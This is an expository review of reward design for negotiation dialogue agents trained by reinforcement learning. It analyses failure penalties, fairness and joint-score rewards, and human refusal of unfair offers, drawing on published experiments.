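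On Deal or No Deal, the word-level agent trained for fairness averaged 5.7 points with people, the highest of any system and almost twice the 2.9 points of the word-level agent trained to maximize its own points. Its dialogues were also the shortest, because most of its offers were reasonable and people accepted them at once. A fair division in this game can be worth a lot to both sides, as the 7–7 division between Alice and Bob shows. The act-level fairness agent averaged 4.2 points to its partner's 5.4, which would be consistent with giving way after it heard the other side's offer.

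### Repetition in the word-level agents

Reinforcement learning reduced the word-level agents on CraigslistBargain to a handful of sentences. Each agent's three most frequent sentences made up 81.6% of what the utility agent wrote and 100% of what the fairness and length agents wrote. Their human-likeness scores fell from 3.0 to between 1.7 and 1.9. On Deal or No Deal, the agents usually chose an offer that suited the reward and repeated it, as in "i need the ball."

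None of the rewards includes a term for variety or relevance, so once a sentence works on the simulated partner, nothing discourages the agent from using it everywhere.

Adding imitation updates might not have fixed the language of the agents that He and colleagues trained without them on Deal or No Deal. Zhao and colleagues used one imitation update for every four reinforcement updates on the same game, and their word-level agent's repertoire still shrank to five messages. In Zhao and colleagues' travel-enquiry task, even one imitation update per hundred made the language more natural, but it also limited the reward the agent could reach.

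Agents that chose dialogue acts did better, scoring between 2.8 and 3.0 for human-likeness on CraigslistBargain, not far below the 3.3 of their imitation model. Their moves could become repetitive, but they still used sentences written by people.

### Did the act-level agents optimise their rewards?

He and colleagues conclude that the act-level agents optimised their different rewards while staying reasonably human-like. The human-likeness scores support the second claim. For the first, the table below compares each agent with its own imitation model on the measure its reward was meant to raise.

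| Task and reward | Acts, before and after | Words, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CraigslistBargain, utility in agreed deals | 0.06 → 1.00 | −0.32 → 1.00 |
| CraigslistBargain, fairness | −0.12 → −0.56 | −0.64 → −1.24 |
| CraigslistBargain, length | 14.0 → 11.8 | 7.8 → 13.8 |
| Deal or No Deal, points | 5.2 → 3.3 | 4.7 → 2.9 |
| Deal or No Deal, fairness | −0.2 → −1.2 | −0.3 → −0.2 |
| Deal or No Deal, length | 7.0 → 11.0 | 5.0 → 9.2 |

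When negotiating with people, the act-level agents improved on the measure they were rewarded for in only two of six cases, while the word-level agents, which the paper presents as the failures, improved in four. On CraigslistBargain, the act-level agent trained for fairness had a worse fairness score than its imitation model, and the one trained for length had shorter dialogues than its imitation model.

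This is partly because the act-level imitation model already had long dialogues and a fairness score near the maximum of 0, so training had less room to improve either. The fairness comparison also has the same problem with averages. A score of −0.56 with a utility of −0.28 shows that the fairness agent gave away more than half on average, but the imitation model's individual deals may have been just as uneven in both directions and cancelled out.

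The evidence for the claim is stronger when the trained agents are compared with each other. On CraigslistBargain, the utility agent had the highest utility of the three act-level agents, the fairness agent the best fairness score and the length agent the longest dialogues. On Deal or No Deal, only the length agent ranked first on the measure it was rewarded for. The reward clearly influenced the agents' behavior, but when they negotiated with people, they often did no better on the rewarded measure than agents trained by imitation.

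The CraigslistBargain agents may still have optimised their rewards against the simulated partner. He et al. kept the version of each agent with the highest reward on validation scenarios, but they report results only from chats with people.

### What the utility agent earned with people

The utility agents' score of 1.00 on CraigslistBargain leaves out failed dialogues. If each failure counts as −1, the act-level utility agent's average reward with people is 0.22 × 1.00 − 0.78 = −0.56, while the act-level imitation model's is 0.84 × 0.06 − 0.16, or about −0.11. Training on the reward therefore produced an agent that earned much less of it with people than the imitation model did. To match that model, the utility agent would have needed to close about 45% of its deals instead of 22%.

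The act-level length agent earned about −0.24 by the same calculation, so it did better on the utility reward than the agent trained for utility. Training did help a little at word level, where the utility agent earned −0.38, compared with −0.49 for an imitation model that conceded too much.

These comparisons depend on the penalty for failure. If failures had counted as 0, the act-level utility agent would have scored 0.22 and its imitation model 0.05. The imitation model scores higher only when the penalty is larger than about 0.27. This recalculation holds the agents' behaviour fixed, but training with a different penalty might have changed it.

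The best result on this measure, about −0.08, came from a system that He et al. built without reinforcement learning. It combines hand-written rules with a model trained on recorded dialogues. The model predicts the type of the next move, and when that move is a counter-offer, a rule sets the price halfway between the two sides' current proposals. If the buyer proposes 200 dollars and the seller 250, the system proposes 225. It rejects any formal offer worse than its limit and accepts all others.

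On Deal or No Deal, the rules maintain an estimate of each item's value to the partner. When the two sides disagree, the system gives up the item whose value to itself is lowest relative to its value to the partner, and takes one it estimates is worthless to the partner. The system and its human partners each averaged 5.2 points. Its human-likeness scores of 3.6 and 4.2 were the highest of any program on the two tasks.

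## Why did the trained agents hold out, and would a penalty for failure have stopped them?

The agents held out because their simulated partner usually gave in, so insisting earned more than compromising. Judging by the figures from the 2017 experiment, no penalty for failure, however large, would have made compromise the better policy in training, because the tougher agent failed no more often than the softer one.

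### When holding out pays

Suppose an agent can hold out for a deal worth $d$ points, which the other side accepts with probability $p$, or offer softer terms worth $c$, which the other side accepts with probability $q$. If the talks fail, the agent gets the no-deal payoff $n$. Holding out earns $pd + (1-p)n$ on average, and the softer policy earns $qc + (1-q)n$. Subtracting $n$ from both shows that holding out is better when

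$$p(d-n) > q(c-n).$$

Each side of the inequality is the chance of a deal multiplied by what the deal adds to the no-deal payoff. A tougher agent can lose some deals and still have a higher expected payoff if its remaining deals are sufficiently better.

In the experiment by Lewis and colleagues, the agent trained by reinforcement learning (RL) without rollouts can stand for holding out and the imitation model for the softer policy. Against the simulated partner, RL closed 89.9% of its negotiations at an average of 7.9 points, and imitation closed 87.9% at 6.2. With failures worth 0,

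$$0.899 \times 7.9 = 7.10 \;>\; 0.879 \times 6.2 = 5.45.$$

With people, RL closed 67.3% at 6.4 points and imitation closed 76.5% at 6.2, so

$$0.673 \times 6.4 = 4.31 \;<\; 0.765 \times 6.2 = 4.74.$$

By holding out, the RL agent scored about 1.7 points more than the imitation agent against the simulated partner, but about 0.4 less against people. People agreed less often than the simulated partner did, and conceded less when they did agree. In negotiations that ended in a deal, the RL agent's advantage was 1.7 points against the simulated partner but only 0.2 against people.

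### How insistence wore down the simulated partner

The simulated partner was an imitation model, so it tended to write whatever was common in the recorded dialogues, and words of agreement are very common there. He et al. give the same explanation for why their own word-level imitation model settled so quickly, since people often write "deal" or "I can do that" when they negotiate.

As a made-up example, suppose such a partner has a 30% chance of accepting a demand each time the agent makes it, no matter how many times it has already refused. An agent that makes the demand once succeeds 30% of the time, but an agent that makes it up to five times succeeds with probability $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%.

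Waiting did not reduce the agent's reward either, because the reward depended on the final division and not on how long the talks took. The 2017 update applies its discount factor backwards from the end of the dialogue, so the last word before a late deal got as much credit as the last word before an early one.

People do not become steadily more likely to give in. Lewis and colleagues report that they often preferred 0 points to capitulating.

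### What a penalty would have done

Let $k$ be the penalty for failure, so that $n = -k$. The advantage of holding out is then

$$(pd - qc) + (p - q)\,k.$$

The penalty therefore affects the advantage only through the difference between the two agreement rates. In simulation the advantage was $1.65 + 0.02k$, which grows with the penalty. With people it was $-0.44 - 0.092k$. The table gives the average reward each system would have earned.

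| No-deal payoff | RL, simulated partner | Imitation, simulated partner | RL, people | Imitation, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.10 | 5.45 | 4.31 | 4.74 |
| −10 | 6.09 | 4.24 | 1.04 | 2.39 |
| −100 | −3.00 | −6.65 | −28.39 | −18.76 |

A heavier penalty would have made RL look better still in training, while its results with people, measured the same way, got worse.

The gap of two percentage points in agreement with the simulated partner could easily be noise, but this hardly affects the conclusion. If RL's true agreement rate had been one percentage point below imitation's, the penalty for failure would have had to exceed about 140 points to reverse the ranking, in a game where the best possible score is 10. If it had been five percentage points below, the penalty would still have had to exceed 22 points.

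This reasoning treats each system's averages as fixed, but they would change during real training. A penalty changes the size of every update, and the agent might have found a third policy better than either of these. Averages also hide variation between dialogues. Even if the RL agent closed more deals overall, the partner may have refused some demands more often than softer ones, and a penalty would have discouraged those demands.

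Suppose the agent can adjust its demand, and its partner accepts a demand for $d$ points with probability $p(d)$. The agent should then maximise $p(d)(d-n)$. If the chance of acceptance falls in a straight line, from certainty when the agent asks for nothing to zero when it asks for all 10 points, the best demand is $(10+n)/2$. That is 5 points with no penalty and 4 with a penalty of 2. But if the partner accepts every demand equally often, the best demand is all 10 points at any penalty, so a penalty lowers the agent's demand only when the partner is more likely to refuse larger demands.

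The experiment by He and colleagues comes closest to a practical test of such a penalty. Their no-deal payoff was −1, yet their utility agents still failed to reach a deal in most of their negotiations with people. On CraigslistBargain, where the agent's target is worth 1 and the midpoint 0, this penalty turns the inequality into $2p > q$, so insisting on the target price is better than offering the midpoint as long as the partner accepts the target more than half as often as the midpoint. A simulated partner that often agreed after a few turns of insistence probably met that condition easily.

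In negotiations with people, a penalty of 0.27 for failure was enough to rank the act-level imitation model above the utility agent. The penalty of 1 was nearly four times as large, but it did not produce a more flexible agent, presumably because the agent had learned how often its demands succeeded, $p$, from a partner that gave way, whereas people did not. Changing the partner would have changed $p$.

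### Rewarding agreement

Designers can also give the agent a bonus $b$ for every deal. This produces the same ranking of policies as lowering the no-deal payoff by $b$, because the inequality depends only on the difference between the payoffs for a deal and for no deal. *EmoDistill*'s +2 for a deal and −2 for failure therefore gives the same ranking as a penalty of 4 with no bonus.

Either version can help when the tougher policy closes fewer deals in training ($p < q$) but still earns more without a penalty. The penalty then has to satisfy

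$$k > \frac{pd - qc}{q - p}.$$

Suppose a demand worth 8 points succeeds 60% of the time, a demand worth 5 succeeds 90% of the time, and failure scores zero. Holding out for 8 then earns 4.8 points on average, while asking for 5 earns 4.5. A penalty of more than 1 point for each failure would make asking for 5 the better policy.

A larger bonus for agreement or penalty for failure makes the terms of the deal matter less. An agent rewarded for agreement alone has no reason to prefer a good deal to a bad one, and the easiest way to get agreement is to give the other side whatever it asks for. In the straight-line model, a penalty of 10 brings the best demand down to zero. The word-level length agent had the highest agreement rate of any RL agent on CraigslistBargain, and it did so by settling close to the other side's target.

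A penalty can also make the agent accept deals that its user would be better off refusing. Suppose the buyer of the 275-dollar television, whose target is 192, can get the same set from another seller for 220. Walking away is then worth about 0.33 on the utility scale, but an agent trained with a no-deal payoff of −1 would accept a price of 270 dollars, a utility of −0.88, rather than end the talks. Its user would pay 50 dollars more than the other seller charges.

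If the agent instead has a good enough alternative to a deal, toughness is correct even if it loses deals. With the 2017 figures for people, the RL agent would have outscored the imitation agent if a failed negotiation had been worth more than about 4.7 points to it. A seller with another buyer waiting may be in that position. Deal or No Deal offered no such alternative, so a no-deal payoff of 0 was accurate. A penalty would have misstated the value of failure to compensate for wrong assumptions about how people respond.

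### Why people refuse offers that beat nothing

A person who cared only about points would accept any deal worth more than 0. Economists study departures from this with the ultimatum game, introduced in 1982. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. According to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* (2024), responders almost always accept fair offers but often reject offers below 40% of the total.

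People hold programs to much the same standard as they hold other people. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, asked participants for the smallest share of 10 units they would accept. The average was 4.12 when a person made the offer and 4.17 when ChatGPT made it on a person's behalf. Participants who did not know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT behaved as they did towards people. The crowd workers in the 2017 tests mostly believed their partners were human, so they probably judged them as they would judge a person.

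In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) tested refusal in bargaining over several rounds. In their laboratory in Osaka, 78 participants divided 100 points with another participant or with the language model GPT-5.4. A responder who rejected the opening offer could make a counter-offer, but delay reduced the value of any later deal. At the second stage, the responder's points were worth only 40% of face value.

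The model nearly always opened by offering 40 points. Responders could not gain by rejecting this offer, since even keeping all 100 points at the second stage would be worth only 40, but some rejected it anyway. When the model's points went to no one, responders accepted 86.0% of its opening offers below 50 points, almost the same as the 85.3% for such offers from people. Responders rejected 18 opening offers in this condition, and each time their own counter-offer, even if accepted, would have earned them less than the offer they rejected. Their counter-offers gave the model about 19 points on average, leaving them with 81 points worth about 32.

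Older experiments often found that people were more tolerant of machines. In *Money talks* (2014), 28 participants rejected 34% of offers from people and 18% of offers from computers, counting fair and unfair offers together. But *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* (2013) found almost no difference: responders accepted 52% of human offers and 53% of computer offers. Recent results conflict too. A news report by Whitehead, *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI*, describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to accept 10 cents out of a dollar from an AI partner than from a human one. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected disadvantageous offers more often from an AI system than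 from a human.

Niszczota and Antoniou studied what 2,658 people in Britain and the United States consider appropriate. They paid participants for correctly guessing the most common judgement, to measure shared norms instead of private opinions. Participants judged it more appropriate to reject an offer from a language model acting for someone than an offer from a person.

Who loses from a rejection also seems to matter. Fu and colleagues added a condition in which the model's earnings could determine another participant's payment, and acceptance of its unfair offers rose to 97.6%. They didn't explicitly tell participants that someone else might lose, so the result depends on participants having worked this out. It fits an earlier finding in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, by Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, that participants gave up more money when an algorithm's earnings benefited a person. The person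 who benefited in Fu and colleagues' experiment had not chosen the offer. People might be less forgiving of someone who sends a program to bargain, since that person has at least chosen to use it.

Two smaller studies are closer to dialogue. In *A Selfish Chatbot Still Does not Win in the Ultimatum Game*, Beaunay, Jacquet and Baratgin (2022) had 92 participants bargain over 10 units, either face to face or through a chatbot, with opponents that played selfishly, rationally or at random. When the opponent was selfish, participants lowered their offers more readily in the chatbot condition. The researchers conclude that a chatbot can convey intentions without tone of voice or facial expression. Baker, Cabrera and Joy had participants chat online with a partner they believed to be an AI before dividing 10 dollars. Their preliminary data suggest that people will lose real money to refuse an unfair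 offer from such a partner.

The responder in the ultimatum game knows the whole split, but a person in Deal or No Deal knows only their own points. They have to judge the partner's fairness from the items it demands and whether it ever gives anything up.

### Unfairness, or something else?

Lewis and colleagues' crowd workers may have walked away for less principled reasons. The money was trivial, the program kept repeating itself, and some workers may have misunderstood the deal. Each probably contributed, but there is evidence that none is the whole explanation.

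The stakes in Deal or No Deal were even lower than they look, because workers in the recorded human dialogues earned a bonus only for a maximum score. A worker offered 4 points therefore earned no more money by accepting than by refusing. If the same terms applied in the tests with the trained agents, much of the refusing there cost no money. *Money talks* found that refusal became less common with more money at stake but was still frequent, with participants rejecting 56% of unfair offers when the sum was small and 38% when it was large.

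Confusion certainly causes some failures, and the 2017 agreement rates do not distinguish refusals from cases where the two sides recorded a deal differently. But in the bargaining experiments, participants still refused even when researchers had tried to rule out misunderstanding. Fu and colleagues admitted only participants who had answered every question in a quiz on the rules, and Dvorak and colleagues used control questions.

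Responders also react to what the proposer could have done instead, which would be odd if they were merely confused. In *There's Something about a Fair Split* (2012), participants rejected an offer of 2 units out of 10 47.3% of the time when the proposer could have chosen an equal split, but only 18.6% of the time when the only alternative was worse for the responder. The money was identical, so the difference must come from what the choice revealed about the proposer.

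Irritation is harder to separate from a sense of unfairness, since unfair offers are irritating. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023) compared the ultimatum game with a version in which the proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses. Participants rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ordinary game but only 6.5% in the other. They could have vented their annoyance by refusing in either game, but they mostly refused when it took something away from the proposer, which suggests that venting wasn't their main motive. The researchers acknowledge that emotion could still be a cause, because the ordinary game might provoke stronger feelings.

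None of these experiments involves a partner who repeats the same demand five times, but results from He et al. allow a rough comparison. Their three word-level RL agents on CraigslistBargain all repeated a handful of sentences, and people rated them about equally unlike a human. But the utility agent, which insisted on its target price, closed 31% of its negotiations, while the other two conceded more on price and closed 75% and 85%.

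People were evidently willing to make deals with a repetitive program if the price was good. But a repeated pleasantry is less annoying than a repeated demand, and the utility agent may have done worse because of both its price and its refusal to compromise. He and colleagues believe the refusal annoyed people. If so, repetition hurt the agent by showing people that it would never give way.

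## What does adding the other side's outcome to the reward do?

Including the other side's outcome in the reward can lead to better deals for both sides, but the effect depends heavily on the formula. One published "fair" setting gives the agent a higher reward for a 5–5 split than for a deal in which it gets 7 points and its partner gets 10. Agents trained on the joint score did very well with partners who shared that goal, but selfish partners took nearly everything from them.

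### Four outcomes under five rewards

Let $x$ be the agent's points and $y$ the partner's. The simplest formula is the weighted sum introduced earlier, $x + \lambda y$.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published another formula in 1999 to explain why people in experiments do not simply maximise their own money. Chawla and colleagues turned it into a training reward:

$$r = x - a\,\max(0,\, y-x) - b\,\max(0,\, x-y).$$

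The coefficient $a$ sets the penalty for getting less than the partner, and $b$ sets the penalty for getting more. Chawla and colleagues set both to 0.75 in the configuration they call fair.

A designer can also multiply the two sides' gains:

$$r = (x - n_x)(y - n_y),$$

where $n_x$ and $n_y$ are what each side gets without a deal. The deal that maximises this product is the Nash bargaining solution, after the mathematician John Nash. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) treats agreement with this solution as a core requirement for a trustworthy negotiating agent.

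The table gives the reward for four outcomes, with the agent's points first. Alice got the 8–0 deal from Bob, and the 7–10 outcome comes from a negotiation between a person and one of Chawla and colleagues' agents. The 5–5 deal is invented for comparison.

| Reward | 8–0 | 5–5 | 7–10 | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, λ = 0 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Joint score, λ = 1 | 8 | 10 | 17 | 0 |
| Strictly competitive, λ = −1 | 8 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
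| Fehr–Schmidt, a = b = 0.75 | 2 | 5 | 4.75 | 0 |
| Product of gains | 0 | 25 | 70 | 0 |

With the fair setting, the agent earns 5 for the 5–5 deal and 7 − 0.75 × 3 = 4.75 for the 7–10 deal. It should therefore choose 5–5 if it can, although 7–10 would give the agent 2 more points and its partner 5 more. The agent still earns 2 for the 8–0 deal, in which it gets every item worth points to it, so it would choose that deal over letting the talks fail.

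Separating the two cases shows where this comes from. With both coefficients at 0.75, the Fehr–Schmidt reward is

$$0.25x + 0.75y \ \text{ when ahead}, \qquad 1.75x - 0.75y \ \text{ when behind}.$$

An agent that is ahead gains three times as much reward from a point for its partner as from a point for itself. Once it falls behind, its partner's points reduce its reward, as they do under a competitive reward.

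In Alice and Bob's game, Alice gets a reward of 7.25 from the 8–7 division and 7 from the 7–7 division, so she should choose 8–7. Bob gets only 6.25 from 8–7, because he is a point behind, but would get 7 from 7–7. If Bob were trained on this reward, he should ask Alice for a book that is worth nothing to him, just to reduce her lead.

These coefficients are also unlike those of a typical person. According to *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), estimates from human experiments are usually about 0.6 to 1.0 for $a$ and 0.2 to 0.3 for $b$. With $a$ at 0.8 and $b$ at 0.25, the reward would be 6 for the 8–0 deal, 5 for the 5–5 deal and 4.6 for the 7–10 deal. An agent with typical human coefficients would therefore prefer the most lopsided deal, as long as it got the larger share.

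The formula also reproduces the refusals in the ultimatum game. When the two sides divide a fixed sum, a responder with $a = 0.75$ is better off with nothing than with a share below 30%.

The product of gains is highest for the 7–10 deal, whichever side gets more. It is zero whenever one side gains nothing, so maximising it encourages fairness and keeps either side from ending up with nothing (*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, 2026). The ranking of deals by product also doesn't depend on the units. Doubling all of the partner's values doubles every product, whereas it would tilt the joint score towards the partner.

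Using the product of both sides' gains as the reward could slow early training, because an 8–0 deal earns zero, the same as failing to reach a deal. The product of two losses is also positive, so a deal that left both sides 2 points worse off than no deal would earn 4 unless the designer excluded such deals.

*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) presents another measure alongside the sum and the product, the score of the side that did worse. This minimum is 0 for the 8–0 deal, 5 for 5–5 and 7 for 7–10. Like the product, it favours even divisions without penalising a partner's extra points.

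### When the price is the only issue

These formulas behave differently when the two sides bargain over a single price. In CraigslistBargain, the partner's utility is always minus the agent's, so the weighted sum becomes

$$u + \lambda u' = (1-\lambda)\,u.$$

With $\lambda$ at 1, every price earns 0, so the reward depends only on whether the deal closes. With any smaller $\lambda$, the agent's best price is the same as under the own-score reward, and only the relative size of the penalty for failure changes. If the no-deal payoff is −1, setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 ranks policies exactly as the own-score reward would with a no-deal payoff of −2. Adding some of the partner's score therefore has the same effect as penalising failure more heavily, which does little when the simulated partner keeps giving in.

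The Fehr–Schmidt reward instead has a threshold at $b = 0.5$. When the agent is ahead and its share of the surplus is $s$, its reward is $b + (1-2b)s$. If $b$ is below 0.5, this rises with $s$ and is highest when the agent takes the whole surplus, but if $b$ is above 0.5, the reward is highest at an even split. The fair setting is above the threshold, but typical estimates of $b$ for humans are well below it, so a price negotiator trained with those estimates would have the same ideal price as a selfish one.

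The product of gains, $s(1-s)$, is highest at an even split and falls gradually on either side.

### Agents that invented their own messages

Cao and colleagues compared the own-score and joint rewards in agents that learned without any human text. Two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each, and each agent had a private value from 0 to 10 for each item. The agents took turns until one accepted the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

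The researchers varied the turn limit at random between 4 and 10. With a fixed limit of 10, the first agent could wait until its last turn and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept, as in the ultimatum game.

The agents had up to two channels for communicating. A proposal channel showed each agent the division the other proposed, which was binding if accepted. A linguistic channel carried non-binding strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start. When the proposal channel was closed, the agents still made proposals that determined the division, but neither could see the other's.

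The table shows the two agents' combined score as a share of the highest possible score, giving the range that covers the middle half of the results.

| Reward | Proposals only | Symbols only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 0.81–0.95 | 0.61–0.94 | 0.81–0.95 | 0.62–0.97 |
| Joint score | 0.89–1.00 | 1.00–1.00 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.93–1.00 |

The own-score agents learned to bargain when they could see proposals. They opened with high demands and then compromised, and each ended with a roughly equal share of what it could have earned. Symbols did not help them, as they averaged 0.75 with symbols alone and 0.77 with no communication. With symbols alone, they mostly repeated a single symbol while one agent or the other took all the items.

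The joint-reward agents averaged 0.99 with symbols alone, the best result in the experiment. To see what the messages contained, Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to predict each agent's private values from them. It was right 81% of the time for the second agent, compared with 20% for a baseline without access to the messages. For the first agent, it was right 26% of the time. Evidently, the second agent was reporting its values and the first used them to work out the division. With own-score agents, the predictions were right 21% and 25% of the time.

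This fits a game theory result, cited by Cao and colleagues, that unverifiable messages carry no information when interests diverge enough, because a sender would gain by lying. The own-score agents in Lewis and colleagues' experiment did use words to reach deals, but they started with English learned from people. Cao and colleagues' agents had to agree on what each symbol meant while learning to bargain.

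The joint-reward agents also averaged 0.95 with no communication. Cao and colleagues had expected that a crude strategy might do well here, such as one agent taking every item it values. The joint reward gives agents no reason to avoid this as long as the total is high.

A selfish partner can exploit that indifference, because a joint-reward agent still does better by giving everything away than by failing to agree. A further experiment trained one own-score agent with a community of ten others, some selfish and some trained on the joint score. Against the joint-reward members, it scored between 76% and 100% of its maximum possible score. When it could recognise its partners by name tags, it scored at least 95% in every condition.

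### A language model trained under three weights

Liao and colleagues tested the weighted sum by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own above-average games of Deal or No Deal. They ran up to ten rounds of 500 games each with $\lambda$ at 0, 1 and −1. They also collected 1,175 dialogues between the models and crowd workers.

| Result | Own score (λ = 0) | Joint score (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score with people, before and after | 0.8 → 4.9 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
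| Highest possible score in one game | 10 | 19 |
| Agreement with people | 13.3% → 76.5% | 32.7% → 64.0% |
| Pareto-optimal outcomes with people | 8.9% → 49.0% | 16.3% → 38.0% |
| Agreement with a copy of itself | 6.8% → 96.4% | 6.8% → 91.0% |

The scores are not comparable between columns because the joint score adds both players' points. A joint score of 11.6 is an average of 5.8 points per player.

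After ten rounds, the joint reward had not led to more agreements with people than the own-score reward. That comparison is a little unfair, though, because the joint-reward model's average score peaked at 11.6 and declined before the tenth round. The best possible average in these games is 15, so the model must have reached a deal in at least about 77% of its games at its peak. Its agreement rate was then probably at least as high as the final own-score model's.

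The researchers changed the workers' incentives along with the model's. They paid workers 20 cents for each of their own points in the own-score games and 10 cents for each point of the joint score in the joint games. Workers in the joint games therefore had the same goal as the model and often helped it, for instance by suggesting which items to propose. The results don't show how the joint-reward model would do against someone bargaining for themselves, which is the usual situation.

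The joint-reward model may have lost some deals because its messages were long. Its dialogues grew longer with training, while the own-score model's became shorter. The joint-reward model's messages often included the exact value of every item to it. Workers sometimes didn't read long messages in full and then submitted a division that didn't match.

Liao and colleagues attribute nearly all of the improvement to completing games rather than to better bargaining. The untrained model invented items, misreported its own values and submitted proposals that contradicted what it had just agreed to. During training, the share of such inconsistent messages fell from 27% to 6% under the own-score reward and from 24% to 4% under the joint reward.

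In own-score games with people, the correlation between the number of training rounds and the score was 0.29 with failed games included and −0.04 without them. More training led to more deals, but the deals didn't score higher.

This explains why the own-score reward raised agreement with people here after lowering it in 2017. Lewis and colleagues' imitation model already reached agreement in 76.5% of its negotiations with people. GPT-3.5 started at 13.3%, so it had far more to gain from learning to finish a game, and after ten rounds it also reached 76.5%.

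In a smaller comparison, Liao and colleagues started from a more capable model, GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning it on 300 successful human dialogues from the 2017 dataset brought its score with people to 4.8. It then scored 5.3, 5.7 and 5.5 after successive rounds of own-score training. Own-score training evidently doesn't always lower a competent negotiator's score with people.

The strictly competitive reward failed. With $\lambda$ at −1, the two players' rewards always sum to zero, so no deal can give both a positive reward. So few games earned a positive reward that the researchers also kept games that ended in agreement with a reward of zero.

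The model then learned to submit the items that the other player should receive, instead of its own. Two copies that both did this produced matching records and often reached valid agreements, but the convention worked poorly with other partners. In preliminary tests with people, about 95% of games ended without agreement, and the model did not improve against GPT-4 either. Liao and colleagues attribute the convention to the scarcity of successful games, which let a chance behavior in a few of them dominate the next round of training.

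### A seller trained to split the surplus evenly

In *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, Ryan Shea and Zhou Yu base their reward on the worse of the two sides' outcomes. They aim for the egalitarian bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the smaller of the two sides' gains over no deal. They tested their method on a business-school exercise about the sale of a used car. The seller cannot go below 12,500 dollars and the buyer cannot go above 13,500, so the egalitarian price is 13,000.

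If $m$ is the smaller of the two sides' gains, the seller's reward is $m$ when the seller gets at least its egalitarian share and $-m$ when it gets less. Shea and Yu explain that people care about both fairness and their own outcome, so the agent should aim for an even split but prefer to err in its own favour.

They count failing to reach a deal as worth 100 dollars to each side, because people often refuse deals that would earn them very little. At a price of 13,000 dollars, each side gains 400 more than it would without a deal, so the reward is 400. At 13,200, the buyer gains only 200 more, so the reward is 200.

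Below the midpoint, the formula rewards a seller for giving away more. A price of 12,990 dollars earns −390, while 12,700 dollars earns −100. This may not have mattered in practice, since Shea and Yu trained the agent until all of its simulated games ended at the egalitarian solution.

The method needs no human dialogues. GPT-3.5 generates five possible offers at each point, and a small neural network, trained on 200 simulated games, estimates how well each would turn out. The program searches ahead through possible offers and replies, picks an offer, and uses GPT-3.5 to put it into words. If the talks go on for long, the seller lowers its price to 12,600 dollars and keeps it there until the buyer accepts or leaves.

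Thirty people each bargained with this seller and with a GPT-4 seller that had only been given instructions. The fairness score is 0 for an even split and −1 when one side takes the whole surplus.

| Seller | Average price | Fairness | Negotiation quality, 1–5 | Human-likeness, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $12,702 | −0.61 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Fairness-trained | $13,032 | −0.30 | 4.10 | 3.93 |

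Only the difference in fairness was statistically significant, and it came from making the seller tougher. GPT-4 kept about 20% of the surplus and the fairness-trained seller about 53%, and participants complained that GPT-4 was too easy to bargain with. A reward based only on the seller's own score might also have raised the price, so the experiment does not show that fairness was the better objective.

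It is also weak evidence about agreement, because Shea and Yu removed dialogues in which a person walked away from a price that would have earned them something. They treated these refusals as irrational or a misunderstanding. All of the removed walkaways were from negotiations with GPT-4, which suggests that the tougher seller did not drive people off. But people did refuse profitable offers from the own-score agents, so a test of whether a reward prevents such refusals has to count them. Shea and Yu also removed every dialogue in which their program misread or misstated a price, including all those in which it sold below its limit.

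In simulations, the seller stayed close to an equal split even against buyers programmed to insist on 80% of the estimated surplus. Shea and Yu acknowledge that a determined opponent could still exploit the seller. For example, a buyer who knew the rule for long negotiations could wait for the $12,600 offer.

### Changing the weight without retraining

GPT-4's tendency to concede is common among language models. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people tended towards fair exchanges, whereas language models made concessions to get their proposals accepted. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that an untrained model often treated agreement as valuable in itself and conceded too readily. Putting more weight on the partner's outcome in the reward would be the wrong correction for such a model.

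*ASTRA* (2025) instead changes the weight during the conversation according to how the partner behaves. Its agent chooses offers that maximise a weighted average of the two sides' scores. The weight on its own score averages about 0.9 with a greedy partner, 0.5 with a neutral one and 0.3 with a generous one, which is a $\lambda$ of about 0.1, 1 and 2.3 in the $x + \lambda y$ notation. The agent is close to selfish with a greedy partner, which should offer some protection from the exploitation that Cao and colleagues' joint-reward agents suffered.

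Other researchers set the weight with instructions. Psychologists measure social value orientation, how much people care about others' outcomes, as an angle. At 0 degrees, a person cares only about their own reward, and at 45 degrees, they care equally about both. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) assigned such angles to language-model players in Port of Mars, a game in which players trade resources and invest in a shared system. The more selfish players were far more likely to ask for more than they offered in a trade.

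*Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025) compared selfish and prosocial language-model agents that could break their promises. The selfish agents often delivered less than they had agreed, and they ended with resources worth 300.3 on average, compared with 343.0 for the prosocial agents. In Deal or No Deal, the deal is binding and the players never meet again, so they can't retaliate and have no reason to mistrust each other. Results from that game may therefore understate the value of caring about the partner.

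Papers from 2026 still use different training rewards. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) rewards sellers for their own utility and gives them a fixed penalty for failure. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) gives negotiators a collective reward based on another language model's score of the final agreement, from 0 to 5, with 0 for no agreement.

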